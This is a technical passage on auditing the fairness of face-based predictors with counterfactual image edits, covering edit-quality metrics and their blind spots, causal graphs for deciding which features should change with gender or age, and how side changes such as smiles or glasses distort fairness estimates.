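Because editing tools can change cues other than the intended one, researchers often make more pairs than they need and discard the bad ones. Jung and colleagues filtered their edits of apparent sex this way to build two test sets, CelebA-CF and LFW-CF. Five annotators kept 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA (32%) and 144 of 632 pairs from LFW (23%).

The filtered pairs are cleaner than the raw ones, but they are not isolated edits, because the researchers kept pairs in which makeup had disappeared. They also checked only three attributes for unintended changes, so a change in any other feature could have passed the filter.

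Filtering also changes which faces the test covers. Let $q$ be the share of pairs that survive, $D_K$ the counterfactual disparity on the faces kept and $D_R$ the disparity that a flawless editor would have revealed on the faces rejected. The disparity for the whole sample is

$$D=q\,D_K+(1-q)\,D_R,$$

and the test measures only $D_K$. Suppose a predictor changes its answer on 23 of the 230 CelebA pairs, or 10%. On the 490 rejected faces, a flawless edit might have changed its answer every time or never, so the true rate for all 720 faces could lie anywhere between 3% and 71%.

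Those limits are extreme, but the filter is unlikely to be neutral. A clean-shaven man with medium-length hair needs fewer changes to look like a woman than a man with a full beard does, so his pair is more likely to pass the filter. If the predictor responds strongly to beards, the filter removes many of the faces for which the prediction would have changed. Comparing the rejected and accepted faces by traits such as facial hair, age and skin tone would show how far the sample has shifted.

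Software can do the filtering on a larger scale. Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues (2026), in *Counterface*, built a set of face pairs for testing face recognition. They added or removed 20 attributes, such as sunglasses, makeup and facial hair, on faces from eight demographic groups. They did not edit gender or race. A pair had to meet three requirements: the edited face had to look natural and still show the same person, the requested attribute had to change, and the other attributes had to stay the same. If $c_j(x)$ is a detector's answer for attribute $j$ and the edit targets attribute $i$, the last requirement is

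$$c_j(x')=c_j(x)\quad\text{for all } j\neq i,$$

with exceptions for attributes that the researchers considered related to the target.

They generated 900 candidates for each of the 160 combinations of attribute and group, then checked them until 75 had passed. Seven combinations never reached 75. The final set has 11,821 pairs from 144,000 candidates. This ratio is not the pass rate, because checking stopped once a combination had 75 passes.

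In a later study, people examined 1,583 of the pairs that the automatic filter had accepted. They judged that 96.9% still showed the same person, but only 84.0% met the full requirements. The filter also cannot reject side changes it has no detector for.

### Four measures of an edit

No photograph exists of the same person as another gender, so researchers who develop editors need measures that do not require one. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) derived three such measures in *Measuring Axiomatic Soundness of Counterfactual Image Models* from rules that every counterfactual must obey. Below, $e(x,a,a')$ is the picture an editor returns when given picture $x$ of a person with attribute $a$ and asked for $a'$, and $d$ is the distance between two pictures.

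Composition tests a request that requires no change. If the auditor asks the editor to make a man look like a man, the portrait should come back as it was. The error is

$$d\big(x,\;e(x,a,a)\big).$$

Repeating the request several times, each time on the latest result, reveals small errors that accumulate.

Reversibility tests a change followed by a change back. The editor makes the man look like a woman, then makes the resulting picture look like a man again, and the error is

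$$d\big(x,\;e(e(x,a,a'),a',a)\big).$$

Effectiveness is the degree to which the target attribute takes its new value. It needs a classifier $c$ that reads the attribute from the picture. In its simplest form, it is the share of successful edits:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[c\big(e(x_i,a_i,a'_i)\big)=a'_i\right].$$

Monteiro and colleagues also run classifiers for the attributes that should have stayed the same. Their results come closest to a direct count of unintended changes.

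Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*, left out reversibility because some edits cannot be undone. Once an editor has removed a beard, for instance, nothing in the new picture records what the beard looked like. They added minimality, meaning that the edit should change no more than necessary, and measured it with a score called counterfactual latent divergence:

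$$\text{CLD}=\log\left[w_1e^{P(S_{a'}\leq\delta)}+w_2e^{P(S_a\geq\delta)}\right].$$

Here $\delta$ is the distance between the original and edited pictures, which a separate model computes from their latent codes. $S_{a'}$ stands for the distances from the original to real pictures with the new attribute value, and $S_a$ for the distances from the original to real pictures with the old value. Lower scores are better.

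Suppose the edit makes a man look like a woman. The first probability is the share of real women whose pictures are at least as close to his original portrait as the edited version is, so it rises when the edit changes too much. The second is the share of other men whose pictures are at least as far from the original as the edited version is, so it rises when the edit changes too little. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ depend on how much the attribute should alter a picture.

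### Benchmark results on faces

Melistas and colleagues compared a GAN, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a hierarchical VAE as editors of 64 × 64 pixel CelebA portraits. A VAE compresses a picture into a latent code and rebuilds it, and a hierarchical VAE uses several layers of codes. All three editors followed a causal graph of age, gender, beards and baldness.

*Causal-Adapter* (2026) repeated the tests with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, and a small trained add-on that supplies the attributes. One version also confines each edit to the image regions associated with the attribute. In the table, effectiveness is an F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Lower values are better in the other columns.

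| Editor | Effectiveness, gender | Effectiveness, beard | Composition error | Distance from real photographs | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.909 | 0.296 | 0.282 | 59.4 | 0.299 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.949 | 0.441 | 0.122 | 35.7 | 0.305 |
| GAN | 0.982 | 0.233 | 0.276 | 27.9 | 0.304 |
| Diffusion with add-on | 0.999 | 0.521 | 0.017 | 8.2 | 0.310 |
| Same, localized edits | 0.997 | 0.482 | – | 5.2 | 0.301 |

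The diffusion model's composition error was about a seventh of the best earlier result. All five editors changed gender reliably but were much less reliable at changing beards.

The composition column uses a perceptual distance, which compares how a neural network responds to the two pictures. When Melistas and colleagues compared the pixels directly, their three editors had similar scores, from 121 to 128, although the VAE blurred the faces and the GAN altered facial features and backgrounds. A pixel distance can therefore miss damage that a viewer would see at once. The editors' CLD scores also barely differ, and the blurry VAE has the best one.

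*Causal-Adapter* also measured the perceptual distance between each original and its edited version, a rough measure of how much the edit changes. The distance was 0.157 for gender, compared with 0.087 for age and 0.080 for beards. Localized editing reduced the distance for gender to 0.072, while effectiveness fell only from 0.999 to 0.997. More than half of the measured change was therefore not needed to change the gender classifier's output. Some of that unnecessary change was probably in the hair, since localized editing can change apparent gender without changing the hairstyle.

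A person might need more cues than the classifier to see the intended change, so the smaller edit may not always look convincing. A single distance also adds all the changes together, so a new smile and a new background could contribute equally, even though a predictor of friendliness would respond mainly to the smile.

Results from Monteiro and colleagues show why it is hard for an image editor to score well on every measure. They used a hierarchical VAE with 42 latent variables to edit smiles. When the model carried over all 42 from the original picture, the composition error was 3.7 and effectiveness was 0.848. When it carried over only eight, effectiveness rose to 0.933, but the composition error rose to 20.9. The audit by Seo and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with written descriptions, which preserved more of the person but weakened the edit.

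### Good scores for bad edits

An editor that returns its input unchanged has zero error on composition and reversibility. Monteiro and colleagues tested one on pictures of coloured handwritten digits. When they asked it for a different digit, a classifier found that digit in only 10.5% of the pictures, about the rate expected by chance. They also tested a model that ignored the input and drew a new digit each time. It produced the right digit in 97% of cases, but its composition error was 19.0, compared with about 6 for the same model when it used the input.

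With faces, too, an editor that rarely makes the requested change has little opportunity to disturb anything else. *Causal-Adapter* includes results for VCI, an editor from *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (Wu, McConnell and Iriondo, 2024). When the request was to change eyeglasses, VCI preserved people's smiles with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.90 for a hierarchical VAE, but its score for changing the eyeglasses was only 0.03.

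Composition and reversibility can also be perfect when every edit is confounded. Suppose an editor adds lipstick whenever it makes a man look like a woman and removes it whenever it makes a woman look like a man. A man without lipstick gains it in the first edit and loses it in the second, which restores the original picture, so reversibility is perfect. Composition is perfect because the editor changes nothing when asked for no change, and effectiveness is perfect because it changes apparent gender every time it is asked to. Yet a predictor that responds to lipstick would give different scores to the two pictures in every pair. To find the problem, someone has to check the edited pictures for lipstick.

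CLD has a different weakness: it can prefer an edit that changes more than it should. Suppose an isolated edit leaves a man's portrait so close to the original that no real picture of anyone else is as close. The first probability is then 0 and the second is 1. With equal weights of 0.5, the score is

$$\log(0.5e^{0}+0.5e^{1})\approx0.62.$$

Now suppose another edit also replaces his hair and background, so that 30% of women's pictures are closer to the original than the edited picture is, and 60% of men's pictures are farther away. Its score is

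$$\log(0.5e^{0.3}+0.5e^{0.6})\approx0.46,$$

which counts as better. The cause is that CLD compares the edit with pictures of other people, who differ from the man in their faces, poses and backgrounds as well. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the isolated edit scores 0.16 and the larger one 0.33, so the order reverses. A minimality score therefore means little to an auditor who does not know the weights.

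### Classifiers with the same correlations

A classifier that checks for side changes has usually learned from the same kind of photographs as the editor. If most women in those photographs wear makeup, a makeup classifier may rely partly on feminine features. It could then detect new makeup after a gender edit that added none. A gender classifier that relies on hair could also count an edit as successful when it only lengthened a man's hair.

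The beard edits in *Causal-Adapter* show how hard such measurements are to interpret. After each editor changed people's beards, a classifier checked whether their apparent gender had stayed the same. The F1 score was 0.96 for the VAE, 0.99 for the hierarchical VAE, 0.92 for the GAN and 0.75 for the diffusion model. By this measure, the diffusion model, which is the newest editor, has by far the largest side effect on gender.

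But the diffusion model was also the best at changing beards, and its examples include a bearded woman whose face otherwise still looks female. CelebA has so few bearded women that a classifier trained on it may label her a man because of the beard alone. The editor may also have made some of the women's faces more masculine, as an early version of it did. Either explanation fits a score of 0.75, so an auditor would have to look at the pictures to choose between them.

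Monteiro and colleagues measured how much biased training data harms the classifiers used in such checks. They used pictures of digits in which each digit had a typical colour, except for 1% of the pictures, which were coloured at random. Classifiers trained on these pictures recognized 90.7% of digits in an unbiased test, compared with 99.2% after unbiased training. Their average error in estimating colour rose from 1.4% to 6.3% of the colour scale. Resampling the training pictures to make digit and colour independent raised digit accuracy to 96.7% and lowered the colour error to 4.1%.

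The biased classifiers still ranked the editors in nearly the same order. That helps a developer choose between editors, but an auditor needs to know how much makeup or hair changed in a particular set of pairs. Resampling, like the deconfounding flow, needs examples of every combination.

The problem becomes worse if an editor is trained against a classifier. Melistas and colleagues found that their hierarchical VAE failed to make requested attribute changes, so they trained it further with classifiers that rewarded successful changes. They used different classifiers to evaluate it, but both sets were trained on CelebA and may make the same mistakes. *Causal-Adapter* reports that this extra training left visible artefacts in the faces.

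### Ratings by people

Human raters do not need a labelled training set, but they can judge only what the researchers ask about. Liang and colleagues collected the most extensive ratings of edited faces, using 10,200 faces they had generated with a GAN to test face recognition. Nine people rated each face for skin type, gender, expression, age and how artificial it looked. Their ratings generally matched the intended edits. The researchers also used the ratings to discard faces that looked too artificial, which removed about 2–3% of the pairs.

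Liang and colleagues also collected nine identity ratings for each of 48,000 pairs, on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". They discarded the two highest and two lowest ratings for each pair and averaged the other five.

They describe the raters as consistent, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring answers on a five-step scale are 0.25 apart, so individual raters often differed by a step or more. Averaging nine independent ratings would reduce the standard error to about $0.3/\sqrt{9}=0.1$. That is precise enough to separate "likely same" from "likely different", but ratings from only one or two people would be unreliable for a single pair.

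These identity ratings can support the claim that a person remains recognizable after an ageing edit, but not after a change of apparent gender. The GAN produced male and female versions of each starting face, but the researchers treated them as different people. Both faces in every rated pair had the same intended gender and race, and differed in age, expression, pose or lighting.

Raters may have matched the hair instead of the face, which would have made their task easier. Liang and colleagues blanked out the background, neck and shoulders but left the hair, and faces made from the same starting point often had almost identical hairstyles. When the researchers also removed the hair, they found similar trends. They acknowledge that their edits sometimes changed attributes other than the intended one.

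Even a perfect identity rating would not rule out side changes, because people remain recognizable when they smile, put on makeup or cut their hair. In the human check by Ramesh and colleagues, the share of pairs that preserved identity was 13 percentage points higher than the share that met all the requirements. Checking only that edited faces still look like the same people does not test for the side changes most likely to affect a predictor.

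People and AI judges can also disagree about whether the requested edit worked. In the audit by Seo and colleagues, people gave Step1X-Edit an average of 2.97 out of 5 for following the instruction, while the AI judges gave it 3.90. The AI judges scored 21.6% of its edits as missing or minimal, so people may well reject a larger share.

### Tests with a known answer

For some artificial pictures, a program can compute the correct edit exactly. Wu and colleagues used Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose strokes a program can make thicker, thinner, brighter or darker. They had each editor make such a change and compared its output, pixel by pixel, with the program's.

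The table gives the errors for edits to stroke thickness. MED is an earlier editor based on a hierarchical VAE, and SAE is a simplified version of VCI.

| Editor | Error in thickness | Error in brightness | Error in the whole picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MED | 0.31 | 0.044 | 0.0220 |
| SAE | 0.32 | 0.052 | 0.0067 |
| VCI | 0.20 | 0.042 | 0.0042 |

MED is slightly better than SAE when judged only by thickness and brightness, but its pictures are more than three times as far from the correct ones because it lost more of the individual handwriting. An auditor who checks a face only against a list of named attributes can miss this kind of error, since an editor may get every listed attribute right and still change something else.

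Artificial data can also show how strongly correlations in the training pictures produce side changes. Monteiro and colleagues trained one VAE on digits with random colours and used it to change the digit but keep the colour. The average colour error was 1.5% of the scale. When each digit had its own typical colour in the training pictures, the error rose to 14.2%. When 1% of those pictures had random colours, the error was 3.9%, and resampling reduced it to 3.1%. In this simple case, a few exceptions prevented most of the side change. Faces have many more features, and their correlations are harder to list, so the same share of exceptions may prevent less of the side change.

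When the correct answer is known, researchers can also test the causal graph itself. *Causal-Adapter* used artificial pictures of a pendulum, a light and the resulting shadow. Moving the light should move the shadow and leave the pendulum where it is. After the light was moved, the error in the shadow's length was 0.051 with the correct causal graph, 0.104 with an incorrect graph and 0.235 with no graph.

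Optics determines where a shadow should fall, but no comparable law determines how long the hair should be or whether the face should have makeup when a man's portrait is edited to look like a woman's. Wu and colleagues point out that no definitive measure exists for real faces, and that people have to judge the results by eye.

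## Which changes are part of gender or age, and which are confounds?

Suppose the auditor in the hiring example removes only the makeup that the editor added to the portrait, and the score rises from 0.58 to 0.63. The makeup then accounts for 0.05 of the original gap of 0.13. If wearing makeup is part of looking like a woman, the effect of apparent gender is still 0.13, but if makeup is a side change, the effect is 0.08 and the other 0.05 is confounding. Both figures come from the same pictures and predictor, so more careful measurement won't show which one is right.

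An editor may turn hair grey when it makes someone look older, or change hair length when it makes a man look like a woman. Hair turns grey for biological reasons, whereas hair length and makeup are associated with gender largely by custom. An auditor needs a reason for counting each change as part of the attribute or as a confound.

### Effects and mere correlates

Image-editing researchers usually draw a causal graph to decide which features should change with an attribute. A feature should change if the attribute causes it, but not if the two are merely correlated. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, illustrate the rule with age, gender and grey hair. Growing older turns hair grey, so their graph has an arrow from age to grey hair. Age and gender do not affect each other, but they are correlated in collections of portraits. In CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution set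 of celebrity photographs, women make up 71% of the younger group and men make up 66% of the older group.

Under this rule, an edit that makes a woman look older may give her grey hair but must not make her look like a man. An edit that makes her look like a man must not change her age or hair colour. Edits can also break the rule by changing too little. An editor that keeps everything except age as close to the original as possible will never turn anyone's hair grey, which Pan and Bareinboim count as an error.

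Makeup is harder to classify because social expectations, rather than biology, lead more women than men to wear it. That is still a causal path, like the one from gender to a loan applicant's income. If the causal graph includes social paths, makeup and hair length are effects of gender and should change with it. If the graph includes only biological paths, a beard should change but makeup and hair length should not. Jung and colleagues took roughly the second view when they decided that makeup was not a sex characteristic.

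### Editors built on a causal graph

Dash and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, built an editor that follows the three steps of a counterfactual calculation. First, an encoder $E$ infers a latent code from the picture $x$ and its list of attributes $a$. The code should capture whatever the list leaves out. Next, the user gives one attribute a new value. Finally, the program recalculates every attribute that depends on it in the graph, and the generator $G$ draws the result:

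$$x_c=G\big(E(x,a),\,a_c\big),$$

where $a_c$ is the updated list. For an ageing edit, the graph contains an arrow from "Young" to "Gray Hair", and the program learns from labelled photographs a function of the form

$$\text{Gray Hair}=g(\text{Young},\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for chance differences between people. Switching "Young" off may therefore switch "Gray Hair" on, and the generator draws both changes.

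Pan and Bareinboim let the user choose a "care set", the features that must behave as the graph requires. If the set contains only age and gender, an ageing edit must preserve gender, but hair colour and smiling can change in any way. If the user adds grey hair to the set, it must also behave as the graph requires. In their example pictures from CelebA-HQ, their editor aged people without changing their gender, while two other editors sometimes turned women into men or the reverse.

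In both of these editors, a person draws the graph. In *Facial Counterfactual Generation via Causal Mask-Guided Editing*, Tan, Rajanala and colleagues (2026) had a program learn it from CelebA's labels. Their "neuro-symbolic" approach combines a neural image generator with an explicit set of logical relations, in this case the graph. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm tests which labels remain associated when others stay fixed, and uses the results to infer which arrows are possible. It can also infer that two attributes share a hidden common cause. The editor then redraws only the regions of the face that belong to direct causes of the target attribute. For example, the learned graph connects smiling and gender only through a hidden common cause, so a gender edit should leave the smile unchanged.

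Tan and colleagues measured the average number of labelled attributes that changed per edit. They compared their editor with ACE, an earlier diffusion method that has no causal graph.

| Target attribute | With the learned graph | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 1.63 | 2.94 |
| Age | 1.92 | 3.20 |
| Gender | 3.91 | 3.95 |
| Heavy makeup | 5.18 | 5.18 |

The graph considerably improved smile and age edits but had almost no effect on gender edits, which still changed about four attributes each.

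### What the photographs cannot confirm

In the graph that Tan and colleagues learned, the arrow between age and grey hair runs the other way, from "Gray Hair" to "Young". The arrow is also unstable. When they repeated the search on 500 random resamples of CelebA, grey hair appeared as a cause of "Young" in 28% of the runs, baldness in 22% and attractiveness in 14%. They attribute these low rates to hidden common causes.

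Photographs often leave the direction of an arrow open. If $A$ is age and $H$ is grey hair, one can always write their joint distribution in two ways:

$$P(A,H)=P(A)\,P(H\mid A)=P(H)\,P(A\mid H).$$

The first form corresponds to a causal arrow from age to hair, and the second to an arrow from hair to age. Both fit the data perfectly. Correlations with other attributes sometimes rule out one direction. For grey hair, the better evidence comes from outside the photographs. People go grey as they age, and dyeing their hair grey does not make them older.

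Although age causes grey hair, the reversed arrow describes how viewers judge age from a picture. People labelled CelebA by looking at the pictures, and grey hair is one of the things that make a face look old. Grey hair belongs in an ageing edit whether the graph represents how people age or how viewers judge age. The choice of graph can matter for makeup, because a purely biological graph has no arrow from sex to lipstick, but lipstick makes a face look more feminine to many viewers.

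If the graph is uncertain, it is unclear what to edit, and Tan and colleagues describe their ageing edits inconsistently. In one passage, they say they avoid the hair and let the editor redraw the regions around the glasses and the chin. In another, they say they change the hair and preserve the chin, because a double chin is only correlated with age.

Pan and Bareinboim prove that labelled photographs almost never determine what a counterfactual picture should look like. Their technical report of the same title gives an example in which 40% of older people and 20% of younger people have grey hair. In one model, ageing affects hair colour, and a young man without grey hair has a 40% chance of going grey when the editor makes him older. In a second model, some background factor determines both a person's age group and their hair colour, so changing age alone never changes the hair. Both models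 produce exactly the same mix of people, so nobody could tell them apart from photographs, however many they had.

Drawing an arrow from age to hair rules out the second model, but it still doesn't fix the answer. Take 100 young people, of whom 20 have grey hair and 80 do not. If all of them were older, 40 would have grey hair. If the first 20 all stay grey, then 20 of the other 80 must turn grey, which is 25%. If none of the first 20 stays grey, 40 of the 80 must turn grey, which is 50%. Pan and Bareinboim state these limits as

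$$1-\frac{P(\text{not grey}\mid\text{old})}{P(\text{not grey}\mid\text{young})}=1-\frac{0.6}{0.8}=0.25
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{P(\text{grey}\mid\text{old})}{P(\text{not grey}\mid\text{young})}=\frac{0.4}{0.8}=0.5.$$

Any editor that stays between the limits passes. An auditor can narrow the range further, to exactly 25%, by assuming that ageing never turns grey hair dark again. The 40% in the first model requires some people's grey hair to turn dark as they age.

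The same arithmetic applies to makeup. Suppose that 60% of the women and 2% of the men in a collection wear visible makeup, and that gender causes the whole difference. An editor that makes the men look like women should then add makeup to about 59–61% of the men who wore none. If it adds makeup to all of them, it changes too many faces, even under a graph that allows makeup to change.

### Features that help make up the category

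Editing methods based on causal graphs treat gender, makeup, hair and beards as separate variables with possible causal links between them. Some researchers doubt that gender can be separated in this way. Dash and colleagues followed Denton and colleagues in not editing CelebA's "Male" label, because they thought social perceptions of gender were too inconsistent to support an unbiased graph.

Dash and colleagues edited hair colour, skin tone and fringes instead, and tested a classifier that labels faces as attractive or unattractive. Giving people brown hair changed 9.9% of the labels. Giving them brown hair and pale skin changed 18.6%, and 94% of those changes were from unattractive to attractive. These results are easy to interpret because they concern visible features, but alone they don't show how the classifier treats any social group.

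Denton and colleagues defend such edits by arguing that features like beards may be strongly correlated with a group but "neither constitute nor are determined by" it. Jung and colleagues, however, treat beards as partly determined by sex. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue more generally that many of the supposed effects of sex partly constitute it as a social category.

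A cause comes before its effect and exists apart from it, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks. A constituent is part of what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. Two hydrogen atoms bonded to an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it. If a chemist removes one of the hydrogen atoms, a hydroxide ion remains, with different properties.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is religion. They argue that Sunday Mass helps define the category "Catholic", though they accept that one person can skip Mass and remain a Catholic. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a synagogue, Catholicism would no longer be the same religion. This conflicts with a graph that has arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the resurrection and belief in papal infallibility, because such a graph assumes modularity, which means that one can change any arrow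 without disturbing the others or the meaning of "Catholic".

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The standard causal analysis treats the choice of department as an effect of sex and tests whether sex also affects admission directly. They respond that the tendency of men to study mathematics is part of what sex means in society, so removing it changes the category.

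They support this with a thought experiment about earlobes. An admissions officer who turned away people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally and perhaps unkindly, but this would not be wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. If schools began steering people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, earlobes would become a trait that needs protection. On this view, social patterns make sex discrimination distinctively wrong, and a graph that isolates sex from them leaves out the reason for the test.

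Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument also applies to edited portraits, though they do not discuss them. If makeup and hair length are among the practices through which a society marks people as women, an edit that changes only the shape of the face isolates a physical trait more like earlobe shape than gender. The objection is weaker for age edits, because hair goes grey regardless of how society interprets it.

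A trait can be common among women in a dataset without being part of gender. If the women smile more than the men, for example, counting smiling as part of gender still requires an argument. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose "constitutive diagrams", which would map the practices that make up a category, but they leave open how to decide what a diagram should include.

Kohler-Hausmann made a related point in 2018 with the example of a man and a woman who go to a job interview in the same dress. Only the man is breaking a social norm. Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, agrees that this would be a poor test of sex discrimination. A portrait edit has the same problem if it makes a woman look like a man but leaves her lipstick in place. A lower score could be a response to a masculine face or to a man wearing lipstick.

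In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) extend the doubt to counterfactuals about all social categories. Assessing the claim that a university would have admitted Nora if she had not been Latina requires a view of what being Latina is. They distinguish the views that race is a biological kind, that it does not exist, and that it is a social construct tied to hierarchy. Only the first view makes it easy to change someone's race and nothing else, and they consider that view scientifically outdated.

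One also has to decide which alternative Nora is most similar to the real one, and Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that this takes a value judgement because similarity is too vague to settle it. The same problem arises in choosing a female counterpart for the male applicant in the hiring example. She could resemble him by having the same short haircut, or by having a haircut that is as ordinary for a woman as his is for a man.

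### Perceived traits, separable elements and signals

One reply, which Greiner and Rubin (2011) propose in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, is to study the effects of perceived traits instead of actual ones. Greiner, in *Timing Is Everything*, adds that the treatment then naturally begins when the decision maker first perceives the trait. This removes a large part of the problem for a portrait test. The auditor doesn't have to imagine the applicant living his whole life as a woman, with a different education and perhaps no interest in this job. His qualifications stay the same because he acquired them before the system received his picture.

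The proposal does not settle whether to change his hair. He also had it cut before the system received the picture, which suggests keeping it fixed, but viewers perceive gender partly from hair length. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the appeal to perceived race on similar grounds, arguing that people have no agreed perception of race that a researcher could vary.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, develop this objection with an imaginary society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people two versions of a woman muttering and waving a stick, one with a pointed hat and warts and one without. If viewers only learned from the hat and warts that she was a witch, they would see the rest of the scene the same way in both versions. More plausibly, the category they perceive changes what else they perceive, so viewers of the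 first version see a witch casting a spell, while viewers of the second see a woman talking to herself and waving a branch.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite psychological evidence of this. In one study, people were more likely to see a push as violent when they thought the person pushing was Black. In another, people were more likely to categorize someone in high-status clothing as white. But a predictor could lower a score because of long hair without representing gender at all, so "perceived gender" in a portrait test has to mean the gender people perceive in the picture.

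Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not conclude that tests of discrimination are impossible. A feature that is part of the perceived category should vary with it, and a separate feature should stay fixed. A researcher may also have a moral reason to hold part of the category fixed, such as the view that two applicants with the same record deserve the same treatment. The test then measures one kind of unfair treatment instead of the whole effect of the perceived category. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask researchers to state and defend both their account of the category and their moral view.

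Leavitt makes the perception approach precise without holding everything else equal. A researcher controls only the cue, such as a name, and the cue can change perceived race and other perceptions together. Leavitt limits the comparison to cases in which the cue would change perceived race, and allows other perceptions to change too. In a portrait test, this would mean excluding people whose apparent gender the edit doesn't change. The method assumes that the cue affects the decision only through perceptions, which is false if a predictor responds to traces of editing that no viewer would notice.

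In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, Sen and Wasow (2016) treat race as a bundle of elements and argue that researchers can study the effects of some of them separately. An auditor could do the same with gender by editing hair length, makeup and jaw shape one at a time. If makeup lowered a score, the auditor could report that without needing a theory of gender. The observable edits that Denton and colleagues recommend have the same advantage.

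But the effects of the elements may not add up to the effect of the bundle. Suppose that longer hair alone lowers the applicant's score by 0.01, makeup alone by 0.02 and a softer jaw alone by 0.02, while all three together lower it by 0.13. The remaining 0.08 comes from the combination. Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow do not explain which elements belong in the bundle. He also points out that a name on a résumé is a proxy for race, not a part of it.

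In Weinberger's proposal, a researcher running a résumé test changes the applicant's name, a signal of race, to what it would probably have been if the applicant were of another race. The applicant's race stays the same. Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises a painting's price. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The offers can show how much buyers value authenticity, even though the label doesn't make a painting authentic.

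Weinberger uses the same idea to answer Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society divided into Royals, who wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals, who step off the pavement to let Royals pass. If a Non-Royal borrowed a cape and stick and others then stepped aside, the experiment would show that they treat Royals differently. It would not explain why Royals have their privileges or whether the arrangement is just. He argues that Kohler-Hausmann conflates what makes discrimination wrong with how to detect it.

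Weinberger's reply suits the portrait test best. It lets an auditor look for discrimination without a complete theory of gender, and it gives a reason to change several features together. If a portrait is meant to signal that the applicant is a woman, the features that signal this should be ordinary for a woman. This explains what is wrong with both the dress test and the leftover lipstick.

It doesn't remove the need to sort features, however. A résumé test usually changes one name, whereas a face carries many possible signals at once. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal depends partly on social facts and on moral questions about discrimination. Someone still has to decide whether makeup signals gender where the predictor will be used, and whether an employer's system should be allowed to use it.

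### A list drawn up before the edit

An audit therefore needs a written list of the features that may change, with a reason for each. The right list depends on what the auditor wants to know, as in these examples.

| Question for the audit | May change | Must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system respond to looking older? | Wrinkles, grey hair, hairline | Apparent gender, glasses, expression |
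| Does it respond to a feminine face with the same styling? | Shape of the face, beard | Hair length, makeup, expression |
| Does it respond to someone who presents as a woman? | Shape of the face, beard, hair length, makeup | Skin tone, expression, background |

The second question is narrower than the third, because holding hair length fixed excludes part of how people present their gender. Neither list is correct for every audit, so two auditors who use different lists may get different results without either making a mistake.

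The list should also cover features that nobody expects to change. In Pan and Bareinboim's method, anything outside the care set can change freely, so an edit may alter a feature the auditor forgot to list. It is safer for an audit to require every unlisted feature to stay the same. For features that may change, the auditor should say roughly how often they should change, since an editor that turns every older person's hair grey exaggerates the effect of age.

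To find reasons for how they sort features, researchers can answer Kasirzadeh and Smart's questions before testing: what the category is, whom they consulted about it, why they consider the two versions of a person similar, and whether their choices could cause harm. The timing matters because the sorting can change the result. An auditor who waits for the scores can call makeup part of gender and report a gap of 0.13, or call it a confound and report 0.08. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann warn that when researchers do not explain how they sort features, they appear to have done it after the fact. If the auditor cannot decide about makeup in advance, the honest course is to plan both comparisons and report both numbers.

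## How do side changes distort a fairness estimate?

Once an auditor has decided which features may change with gender or age, every other change in the edited portrait is a side change. How far it distorts the result depends on how much the feature changed and how strongly the predictor responds to it. Over a set of counterfactual pairs, the mean score difference is roughly

$$M=\tau+\sum_j s_j\,\Delta_j+A.$$

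Here $\tau$ is the effect of the target attribute, which the auditor wants to know. $\Delta_j$ is the average change in side feature $j$, such as smiling, and $s_j$ is the predictor's sensitivity to that feature, measured as the change in score per unit change in the feature. $A$ is the effect of editing artefacts, such as a blurred hairline. If the predictor doesn't respond to a feature, $s_j$ is zero and changes to that feature don't affect the result.

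The sum covers only changes in the picture, not what the predictor associates with them. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) describes a related problem with written scenarios. When researchers call a country a democracy, readers also change their beliefs about where it is, even though the text doesn't mention its location. A hiring system might likewise associate a feminine face with lower-paid jobs and score it accordingly. In a fairness test, the effect of that association belongs in $\tau$ because it is one way of treating women differently, but the effect of a smile that the editor added does not belong there.

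### Masking and false alarms

Suppose the hiring system takes 0.05 off the score of anyone who looks like a woman and adds 0.06 for a smile. The editor learned from photographs in which women smile more, so it adds a smile whenever it makes a man look like a woman. The auditor measures

$$-0.05+0.06=+0.01$$

and reports that the system slightly favours women. The smile has masked a real penalty.

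Now take a system that ignores gender but adds 0.10 for glasses. The editor removes glasses in 40% of the pairs, so the average change in glasses is −0.4 and the auditor measures

$$0+0.10\times(-0.4)=-0.04.$$

Removing the glasses causes this gap, which could be mistaken for a penalty for women. The gap's size depends on the original photographs, since an editor can remove glasses only from people who wear them. If another auditor used the same editor and system on a younger group, and the edit removed glasses in only 10% of the pairs, the gap would be −0.01.

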